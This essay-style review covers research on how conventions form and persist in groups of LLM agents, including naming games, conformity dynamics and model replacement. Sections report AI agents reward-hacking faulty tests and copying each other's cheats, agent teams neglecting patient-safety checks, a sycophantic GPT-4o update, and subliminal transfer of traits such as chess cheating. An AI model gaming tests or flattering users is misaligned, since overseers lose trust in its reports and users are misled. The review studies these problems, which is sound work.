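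The October 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* lists these numbers for every model and pair of words. For GPT-4o, the number is −0.918 for "African" and −0.616 for "White", so both words are stable. A group that began with everyone using "White" would keep using it, but large groups that start with empty memories never settle on it. For Llama 3.1, the number for "White" is +0.433, so even a group that began in full agreement on it would drift away after a slight disturbance. Both words were stable in all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but in only two pairs with Llama 3.1.

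### Changing the model or changing the start

In a large GPT-4o group, both outcomes are stable, as the first premise of the case for acting early requires. The second premise largely fails, because chance events in the first few rounds don't affect the result. Such events also matter little in Arthur's market when one taste is clearly more common than the other. A regulator who wanted "White" to win would do better to change the model or the options agents choose from than to supervise the group's first interactions.

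A deliberate early push could still work where both outcomes are stable, but it would have to be large. In the invented example, a group of 1,000 agents would normally start with about 500 using "African", and getting the group past the ridge would mean converting 150 agents. In a group of ten, converting two would be enough. Where the weak word is unstable, there is no early opportunity to miss, because even converting everybody would not last without continued support.

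These results come from a very simple setting in which every agent in a group ran on the same model, any agent could meet any other, and there were only two words. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, and larger groups again became more predictable. They did not test groups that mixed models.

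Mixing agents from different developers could matter a good deal, because a group with evenly balanced leanings might start near the point where small early events decide which convention it settles on. A policymaker could then learn something from the developers' market shares about how much early events matter.

### When agents deal mostly with their neighbours

Agents in real use don't meet one another at random. A company's purchasing agent, for example, may deal with the same few suppliers every week. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each could play only with three neighbours. They used ten letters throughout and tested eight network shapes with memories of two, five or ten rounds, running each combination 18 times, for 432 runs.

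The typical run had narrowed to three letters or fewer within 200 pairings, but only a minority of runs had reached a single letter after 400. More letters stayed in use in networks with tight clusters, because agents inside a cluster reinforced one another's choice and seldom met agents that used a different letter. More letters also stayed in use when agents had longer memories.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the games for up to 1,600 pairings and measured how long each group took to reach its own lasting level of disagreement:

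| Network | Memory of 2 rounds | Memory of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 419 pairings | 615 pairings |
| Clustered or centralised | 926 pairings | 190 pairings |

The groups that settled fastest took 190 pairings, or about 24 per agent, but their members ended up disagreeing. Each cluster of agents had found a letter that worked locally and stopped looking for another. Agents that linked two clusters did worse than their neighbours because they kept receiving conflicting signals. A firm whose agents worked across two such clusters would notice the problem long before a firm whose agents all worked within one.

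For policymakers, this means that there may be several local conventions, each settled early, rather than a single shared one. Whoever trades between groups with different conventions would have to deal with the mismatch. The experiment also suggests that designers can influence agreement without retraining the model, by changing how much agents remember and whom they meet. Agents with short memories in evenly spread networks came closest to full agreement, with 99.6% of late pairings ending in a match, against 85.2% when the memory was ten rounds.

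Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded situations to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of them, and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that the models have similar individual habits, but groups of them could still settle on different conventions. In the Llama 3.1 experiments, a slight asymmetry in a few kinds of record could decide which word an entire group adopted, and the roughly 5% of choices that differ between models could easily include such an asymmetry.

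### The same small society, ten times over

The naming game leaves out nearly everything that agents do. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied much freer interaction in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Their 50 agents all used the same Qwen model but had different personas, and each wrote its own memory. The agents had no task and could communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 65 hours or more each time.

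Of 37 measures of the agents' networks and behaviour, 32 were stable across the ten runs. In every run, agents contacted many others at first, then kept only a few as lasting partners. Almost any single run would have been enough to estimate how dense the network would be and how often a contact would become a lasting one.

Which agents paired up was much less predictable, though not random. Alisch and colleagues counted the pairs that lasted in several runs and compared the total with what they would expect if each agent kept its usual number of partners but found them by chance. Pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected, and those that lasted in at least five were 2.7 times as common, so something about particular agents drew them together. But the effect disappeared when the researchers used Llama 4 Scout instead. Only 11 pairs lasted in at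 least three runs, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

Early events had some influence on individual relationships but barely affected the overall structure. When two agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact, they became lasting partners 1.24 times as often as usual, which raised the rate from 4.2% to only about 5.2%. The researchers estimated these emotions from the model's internal activity.

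The choice of model affected that structure far more. An agent in the original set-up kept about three lasting partners, while an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same personas and platforms, kept about 39 of a possible 49. The researchers ran the Gemini version only once. The result fits the group-size findings, in which replacing the model also changed the outcome more than replaying history did.

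An agent's history does affect its behaviour, however, through its memory. Alisch and colleagues swapped either the personas or the memories of two agents and gave them personality tests. Across 20 pairs, either swap moved an agent's answers about 60% of the way towards those of the agent it had swapped with, and memory had a slightly larger effect than persona. In another test, they gave one agent the memory and conversation history of an agent that had fallen silent, then restarted the world. The recipient kept its own persona but took no action on any platform for the next 24 hours.

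All 20 swaps involved one unusual agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so the 60% figure may not hold for more ordinary agents. The result still suggests that some habits are stored in the files an agent carries, which its operator can inspect, edit or delete. Changing those files would take much less work than training a new model, at least while one operator controls them.

### Whether the models already knew the game

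Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that groups of agents may agree on a name because their training data contains accounts of coordination games in which groups do so. They gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified the set-up as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge.

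Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the experiment's code limited an agent's options to the matching word after each success, which would make agreement trivial. The original researchers replied that this is a standard part of the naming game. Their later group-size simulations are a better answer, because the groups still agree even though agents' options are never narrowed and their memory only drops the oldest round when a new one arrives.

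In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond to the larger charge, that the models were following a memorised script. They asked several models whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population, and every model wrongly answered one opponent. Sticking with the first word that works is the best plan against one opponent, but in a group it would prevent agreement, because different pairs would stick with different words. A memorised script also would not explain why committed agents can overturn a settled word, or why some Llama 3.1 groups abandon one unprompted.

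The reply is persuasive about the group results. Knowing that players should repeat a success doesn't tell an agent which of ten letters the group will settle on, and repeating successes while copying partners after failures doesn't alone produce agreement. But the models may well have learned those individual habits from the textbooks. Barrie and Törnberg note that people can be influenced in the same way, since economics students reach the textbook outcome of such games more often than others do.

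Where a habit came from matters less than whether agents in commercial use also show it. They might, because they have learned from the same textbooks. But a real negotiation over a used bicycle looks nothing like a table of payoffs, so a model that behaves one way because it recognises the game may behave differently when it doesn't.

### What the agents have at stake

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises a different problem with the payoffs. The experimenters told the agents to collect points and gave points for matching, so it is not surprising that the agents matched, and formal models predict that they would. The experiments show that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own.

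Anagnou and Salge propose a stricter test for a norm than uniform behaviour. Agents must behave alike, their reactions to one another must keep the behaviour going, and similar groups must be able to end up with different behaviour. The race between high-frequency trading firms to react to prices a few milliseconds sooner is their example of a pattern that fails the last requirement. The firms push one another into it, but every such market ends up in the same race because the rules of trading reward speed. Changing those rules, for instance by handling orders in batches, would stop the race at any time.

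By this test, the small groups in Ashery and colleagues' study formed norms, but only weakly, because they settled on some letters so often. The large groups in the later study did not form norms, since every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. Anagnou and Salge therefore class that result with the trading race, even where the other word would have been stable.

The objection about payoffs applies less to the study by Alisch and colleagues, who gave their agents no goal and still found stable patterns. But those were patterns of contact, which didn't require agents to match one another. Commercial agents fall between agents with explicit payoffs and agents with no goal. Anagnou and Salge describe a purchasing agent with instructions to "get a good deal" and a trained tendency to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. No one has assigned points to either aim, so the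 conventions that form among a million such agents will depend partly on how training has balanced the two.

To study this, Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing agents that have explicit payoffs with agents that have only loose instructions. They also suggest replaying the logs of working systems with some of the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another removed. If a habit disappears in the replay, the agents' reactions were sustaining it. They warn that researchers should measure what the agents do, because an agent may apologise, promise to change, and carry on as before.

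## Whether a settled group can be moved

Replaying a group's logs with something removed, as Anagnou and Salge propose, can show what keeps a habit going. A more direct test is to push a settled group towards a different choice, stop pushing, and see whether it goes back. If it does, early mistakes are easy to recover from, because the group corrects itself once the cause is gone; otherwise, somebody has to push it back.

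De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran this test on groups of 50 agents that could each support one of two opinions, such as tea or coffee. A program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of what the other 49 supported, asked which opinion it wanted to support, and then repeated this with another agent. The agents earned nothing by agreeing. They didn't remember earlier turns, and the prompt didn't tell them what they had supported last time, so the list was their only information about the group's past. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political.

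### Two forces on each agent

De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to pick an opinion at each possible tally. One formula fitted almost every model and pair:

*P*(*m*) = ½ (1 + tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)])

If agents are choosing between tea and coffee, *m* is tea's lead, the share of agents that support tea minus the share that support coffee. A 70–30 split in favour of tea gives *m* = 0.4, and the reverse gives −0.4. *P*(*m*) is the chance that the next agent picks tea. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1 as tea gains support.

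The model's own leaning is *h*. An agent is undecided when coffee leads by *h*, so a 60–40 majority for coffee cancels a leaning of 0.2 towards tea. The pull of the majority is *b*. When *b* is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either drink, whatever the others support. When *b* is large, it nearly always joins the bigger side.

Physicists have long used this formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field, so De Marzo and colleagues could use their existing results.

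### When a group can stay where it would not have gone

If every agent revised its choice at a lead of *m*, tea's new lead would on average be the chance of picking tea minus the chance of picking coffee, which works out as tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]. The group settles when the new lead equals the old one:

*m* = tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)]

If the agents lean towards tea, *h* is positive and the equation always has a solution with tea ahead. The group can also settle on coffee if and only if there is a stable solution with *m* below zero.

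1. Draw both sides of the equation on one graph. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is *b*. If *b* is 1 or less, the curve can cross the line only once, and the group has only one place to settle. So *b* must be above 1.
2. Now increase *h*. The S-curve slides to the left, and its lower part lifts away from the line. The coffee solution disappears when the curve just touches the line, which happens where the curve's slope is also 1. At a crossing the slope is *b*(1 − *m*²), and setting that equal to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*b*).
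3. Put this value of *m* back into the equation and solve for *h*. The result is the strongest leaning towards tea at which the group can still settle on coffee:

*h*ₘₐₓ = √(1 − 1/*b*) − (1/*b*) artanh √(1 − 1/*b*)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. With *b* = 1.5, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658, so the limit is 0.577 − 0.658/1.5, or about 0.14. With *b* = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A lead of 0.14 is a 57–43 split and one of 0.27 is about 63–37, so agents that conform more strongly can hold one another to an opinion they like less.

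In an invented group with *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, which is inside the limit, an agent that sees an even split picks tea 69% of the time. If the group starts evenly split, it ends up with about 99% of its members on tea. But if more than about 71% start on coffee, it settles with about 94% on coffee. This second state is metastable, meaning that a population would not settle there from an even start but can stay there for a very long time. If *h* were 0.3, the state would not exist and the group would settle mostly on tea from any start.

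Some of the real groups stayed with the option most of their members started with, and others moved away from it. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they always moved to self-identification. When 70% of members started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on that option and others on self-identification. When 90% did, almost all runs stayed with biological sex classification. Groups running on the same model also chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, and they moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B moved to self-identification from every starting split, so a majority that is hard to move with one model may not be with another, even when the options are the same.

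Over 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit on 20 pairs for each model, with ten runs per pair. They started each group with 95% of agents on the side they leaned against, and the limit separated the groups that stayed there from those that went back.

These percentages come from particular set-ups. "Gemini" and "ChatGPT" were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, both small models, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs across the limit. The researchers expect the problem to grow with more capable models because the larger model in a family tended to follow the majority more. But the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared. They also use the strong word "misaligned" for these states, which include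 a group settling on pasta when its members lean towards pizza.

### Taking the pressure away

Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on what it was exposed to before, even when present conditions are identical. A piece of iron, for example, stays magnetised after someone removes the magnet. To look for hysteresis in agents, De Marzo and colleagues added agents with a fixed opinion as a pressure they could apply and withdraw, like a magnet.

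Researchers added 35 fixed agents to a Gemma group of 50 ordinary agents choosing between self-identification and biological sex. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed the fixed agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, they added 225 fixed agents, more than four times the size of the group, but the group returned to its original opinion after they removed those agents. The amount of pressure is therefore a poor guide to whether a change will last, which depends on whether the group has a second stable opinion to settle on.

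The researchers also changed the pressure in steps, from 30 fixed agents on one side to none, then to 30 on the other side, and back again. With the same number of fixed agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the change. This evidence is less convincing than the runs in which the fixed agents left altogether, because the group made only 50 updates before each measurement, or about one per agent. A group that was merely slow to respond would also lag behind the pressure.

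Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found something similar in groups of 30 agents, using two small open models. They asked agents that had not accepted a claim, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", whether to adopt it, and agents that had accepted it whether to keep it. Permanent believers brought the group to full agreement, which stayed complete after the researchers removed all outside pressure. The effect was largest for implausible claims, which needed much more pressure to take hold but lasted just as well.

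The prompt probably helped the false consensus last, because it told each agent that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless the claim is clearly false. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that such a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but they only withdrew the pressure and never applied any in the opposite direction. Their experiment shows that a false consensus can last after the pressure stops, which is worrying in itself, but it doesn't show how hard one would be to undo.

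*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 agents in which a group's starting opinions affected how long it took to settle but not where it settled. Dhayalkar asked eight open models how probable a claim was, showed them a peer's estimate, and measured how far they moved over 73,080 exchanges. Each exchange shifted the group's average slightly, in a direction that depended on the model, so the agents were not simply averaging the two estimates. In the simulations, these shifts added up. With four of the eight models, groups became confident of false claims whatever network connected them.

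These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. A model that drifts so steadily resembles one whose leaning *h* is above the limit, and a group of such models can settle in only one place. The agents also saw different information. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent a full headcount, which probably influences an agent more than a single peer's estimate does. To find out whether a group of purchasing agents could get stuck, someone would have to test them with the information they actually see.

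None of these experiments shows a group becoming harder to move over time, even where the group did not move. De Marzo and colleagues' agents have no memory, so a group that has agreed on coffee for a year is exactly as easy to move as one that agreed a minute ago. The difficulty of moving a group jumps when it crosses the dividing line and then stays constant. In Arthur's market, by contrast, the subsidy needed to win a buyer back grows with every sale. If real agents were like these, it would be worth acting before a group settled, but there would be no reason to hurry once it had. Their operator could also replace the model or stop showing them the tally, which would remove the majority's influence. Agents with long memories may well behave differently.

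### Why larger groups stay longer

A group in a metastable state can leave it by chance. In the invented group, about 47 of 50 agents normally support coffee, and that number has to fall to about 36 before the group starts moving towards tea. Agents depart from the majority now and then, so sooner or later 11 extra departures will happen at once. In a group of 500, about 110 would have to happen at once, which is far less likely.

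In the same mathematical model, the average wait rises exponentially with the size of the group, a result set out in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019). The paper proves that this also holds when each member is linked to only a random selection of the others. For the invented group, the formula makes the wait about seven times longer for every 50 agents added, so a group of 500 would wait roughly 40 million times as long as a group of 50.

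*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reported that larger groups in the naming game settled more reliably on the word they favoured. Together, the two results mean that a large population is unlikely to drift into a state it leans against, but also unlikely to drift back out if something puts it there. A lopsided start could put it there, for instance if a supplier shipped a million agents with the same default setting. De Marzo and colleagues also found that agents shown longer lists of peers, up to 500, tended to have weaker leanings and to follow the majority at least as strongly, which would make large groups somewhat easier to trap in such a state.

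### How many people it takes

Experiments with people have focused on how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played the naming game for money, naming pictures of faces, and soon agreed on a name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used a different name.

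In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. The few people who switched eventually went back. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other members adopted the new name, including between 72% and 100% in the groups closest to the threshold. One of the groups that kept the old name had just one fewer confederate than a group that adopted the new one.

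The 25% figure is well known, but Centola and colleagues warn that it isn't universal. In their model, it takes a larger minority to move people with longer memories. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of published estimates from 3.5% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) shows in a model that the minority can be very small if people have a limited tendency to change their views. The critical mass varies even more among AI agents. Ashery and colleagues found that in the naming game it depended heavily on the AI model and the letter.

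Centola and colleagues also did not test whether the new name would last after the confederates left. It presumably would have lasted in the groups that converted fully, because anyone who went back to the old name would have lost money. A regulator who wanted to correct a convention among agents would need to know how much pressure the change takes, which their experiment measures, and whether it lasts once the pressure stops, which the hysteresis tests measure. A correction that needs continued pressure is much less useful.

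### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another, which has more serious consequences than opinions about tea. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In 17 experiments, agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

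When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label mattered even without an example to copy, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them that code passing the tests would be accepted. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

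Rejecting the cheats did not stop later agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96% to 68%. These results are limited evidence that late correction is difficult, because the cheat stayed in the record for every later agent to read. They show that a bad example can spread despite disapproval, but not that the behaviour would continue if the example were removed. Vaid suggests testing this by removing rejected cheats from the record.

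The evidence on persistence comes from giving agents a new problem with an empty record:

| Who solved the new problem | Cheated after the first agent saw an accepted cheat | Cheated after the first agent saw an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The habit carried over to a new task, but mainly within a single conversation. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over, even though it could read the notes. Vaid's large networks showed a similar pattern. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and honest agents that stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

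Warnings worked much better before the cheat was approved than after. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. This is one of the few results here that support acting early, but the two conditions differed in whether the system had approved the cheat, not how long it had been there. A team that had cheated for months without approval might still heed a warning.

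There is some evidence that cheating can continue after the agent that introduced it has left. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found this in several chains of agents working on hard tasks. On the full set of tasks, however, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating.

### Teams that stop checking

A group can also behave badly without anyone setting a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't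 do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7. For two less capable models, the gaps were only about one and five points. But capability didn't predict the gap in general, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

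Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Coders looked after their own modules. Teams tested the whole program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the news results much less well.

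Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but reviewing one another's work mostly didn't, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most dependable design, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent for every model, but on the news task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 teams. Teams writing consulting proposals also improved when they had an independent ethics lead, and improved most when they had a safety document as well.

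These results don't show spread or persistence. Every run began with a new team, so Srinivasan and colleagues compared ways of setting up a team and never tried to reform one that was already careless. Testing that would mean letting a team work without a safety lead for some time, then appointing one and comparing the team with one that had a lead from the start.

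## What survives when models are replaced

The best reason to doubt that agents' behaviour will become hard to change early is that operators can replace the models behind them. An operator whose team of agents is careless may not need to reform it, because it can put a different model behind every agent and start again. A company whose model runs a million agents can change all of them within days, whereas a government that wanted people to haggle differently would have to persuade millions of them, all of whom would remember the old way.

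### Reversing an update in a day

OpenAI did something like this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company released an update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

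The fault came from training. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

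This was an easy case in some ways. The fault was only days old, so OpenAI had a better version to restore. If every earlier version had flattered people just as much, OpenAI would have had to train the behaviour out, which takes longer and may not work. Millions of people could also read the flattery for themselves. The employees in Anthropic's office market never noticed that a weaker model was costing them money, and a company can't reverse a problem that nobody has noticed. OpenAI also couldn't have withdrawn the faulty version from everyone if the model had been open, like Gemma or Llama, because anyone can download an open model's files and keep using them.

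### The long retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also resist losing a model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*), and OpenAI removed most users' access to it at the same time. People began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. Users protested again before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). OpenAI went ahead, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

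OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through the API, the interface that developers build on. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI would withdraw the May 2024 version, the oldest in the API, on 23 October but keep later ones. By then, one campaigner was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. If OpenAI published them, it could no longer withdraw or correct every copy.

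The protests delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. For agents, access through the API may matter more than users' attachment to a chatbot. A firm that built its purchasing software on the May 2024 version could keep using it for over two years. Agents can therefore move to a new model in stages, which makes replacement less effective at resetting their conventions. If a provider moved 5% of agents to a new model each week, the newcomers would mostly meet agents that followed the old convention, and would probably learn it to avoid failed deals. Switching everyone at once would avoid this, but that kind of switch provoked the protests.

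### Text that the next model learns from

A habit can outlast every agent that had it if text those agents wrote is used to train a later model. Agents produce web pages, reports, code and messages, some of which end up in training data. Developers also add model-written text deliberately. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on example answers written by people or by "existing models". A model trained on many examples of a habit is more likely to show it.

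How long the habit lasts depends on how much of the relevant text comes from agents. Suppose that people open with an inflated price in 20% of the bargains they write about, while this year's agents do so in every bargain. If half of each new model's examples come from agents and half from people, and each model copies the average, the next three models will open high 60%, 40% and 30% of the time. If agents supply 90% of the examples, the habit fades much more slowly, and the figures are 92%, 85% and 78%.

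The fading could be slower still in real training, because old text stays on the web and developers increasingly use models to choose training text for later models. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues that had language models choose between product descriptions, abstracts and film summaries written by people and by language models. The models chose the machine-written ones more often than human judges did. A developer that used such a model to select training text could unintentionally raise the share that comes from agents.

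The developer can stop a habit from passing to the next model by keeping agents' text out of the training data, adding more human writing, or training against the habit afterwards. Zhu and colleagues' work on conformity, also from 2025, suggests that later training can help. They took questions that models answered correctly on their own, then showed the models several simulated participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer. Anagnou and Salge think that models pick up this tendency from human text. They say that training to follow instructions reduced it sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but made little difference to two other model families, which had conformed little to begin with.

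### One model trained on another's output

A model can also pass on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

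Cloud and colleagues found that this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model, meaning the same network before its final training. Their explanation is that if the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, an adjustment that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's also moves its weights in general towards the teacher's, including those behind the preference for owls. If the starting weights differ, there is no reason to expect the same adjustment to affect that preference.

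More worrying traits can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names, though its training data contained no names or French that a developer could have found and removed.

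Using a different base model is a more reliable way to break the chain, but researchers disagree about how completely it works. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer in every combination they tried, although it was usually much weaker. They counted a success when a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student that had learned from an unbiased teacher:

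| What teacher and student shared | Runs that succeeded | Typical gain when they did |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these results are for a very small model, Pythia-160M, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after so much training that the student's general ability suffered. But sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities included those for animal names, and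 removing these greatly reduced the effect where Tang and colleagues tested this. Companies training successors to their own models can easily obtain such probabilities, while outsiders usually see only the text.

How much of a teacher model's behaviour passes to a student also depends on the training method. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues had student models learn from a teacher that favoured cats. When they trained all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a tiny add-on to the weights, a common method that takes less compute, it did so 87% of the time.

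Subliminal learning is therefore a bigger concern between updates of one model than between model generations built from scratch. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and if they all started from the same base, a trait could have passed from one to the next unnoticed. But unlike a preference for owls, a convention also depends on what other agents do, and none of these experiments tested whether a student learns the name that its teacher's group had agreed on.

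### Notes left for the next agent

Agents also leave behind memories, shared records and instruction files, which remain when the model is replaced and which a new model may read when it starts work. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's stored memories of a user make flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence that they generally do. The memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues also showed that such files can change how an agent behaves. Deleting or rewriting the files stops old behaviour from passing to the new model this way, but that is difficult when thousands of firms each keep their own.

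Vallinder and Hughes (2025) studied how written advice passes behaviour from one generation of AI agents to the next. In their experiment, which Anagnou and Salge describe, twelve agents running on the same model played twelve rounds of a donor game, in which the recipient gains more from a gift than the giver loses. Each agent followed a one-sentence strategy it had written. The higher-scoring half then survived, and new agents replaced the rest. The new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

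Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. Groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which Vallinder and Hughes attributed to small initial differences.

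The variation between runs suggests that early events can have lasting effects when agents learn from their predecessors' notes. The model also mattered, since the same procedure produced more cooperation with one model than with another. Each run used one model for all ten generations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model changes. A researcher could test this by replacing Claude with GPT-4o after the fifth generation and keeping the notes. If cooperation stayed high, the notes would be sustaining it. If it fell to GPT-4o's usual level, replacing the model would have reset the behaviour despite the notes.

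### Habits that belong to people

People adapt to a model and then want its successor to fit what they have learned. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13% described some practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's quirks, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Many users also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent users in general.

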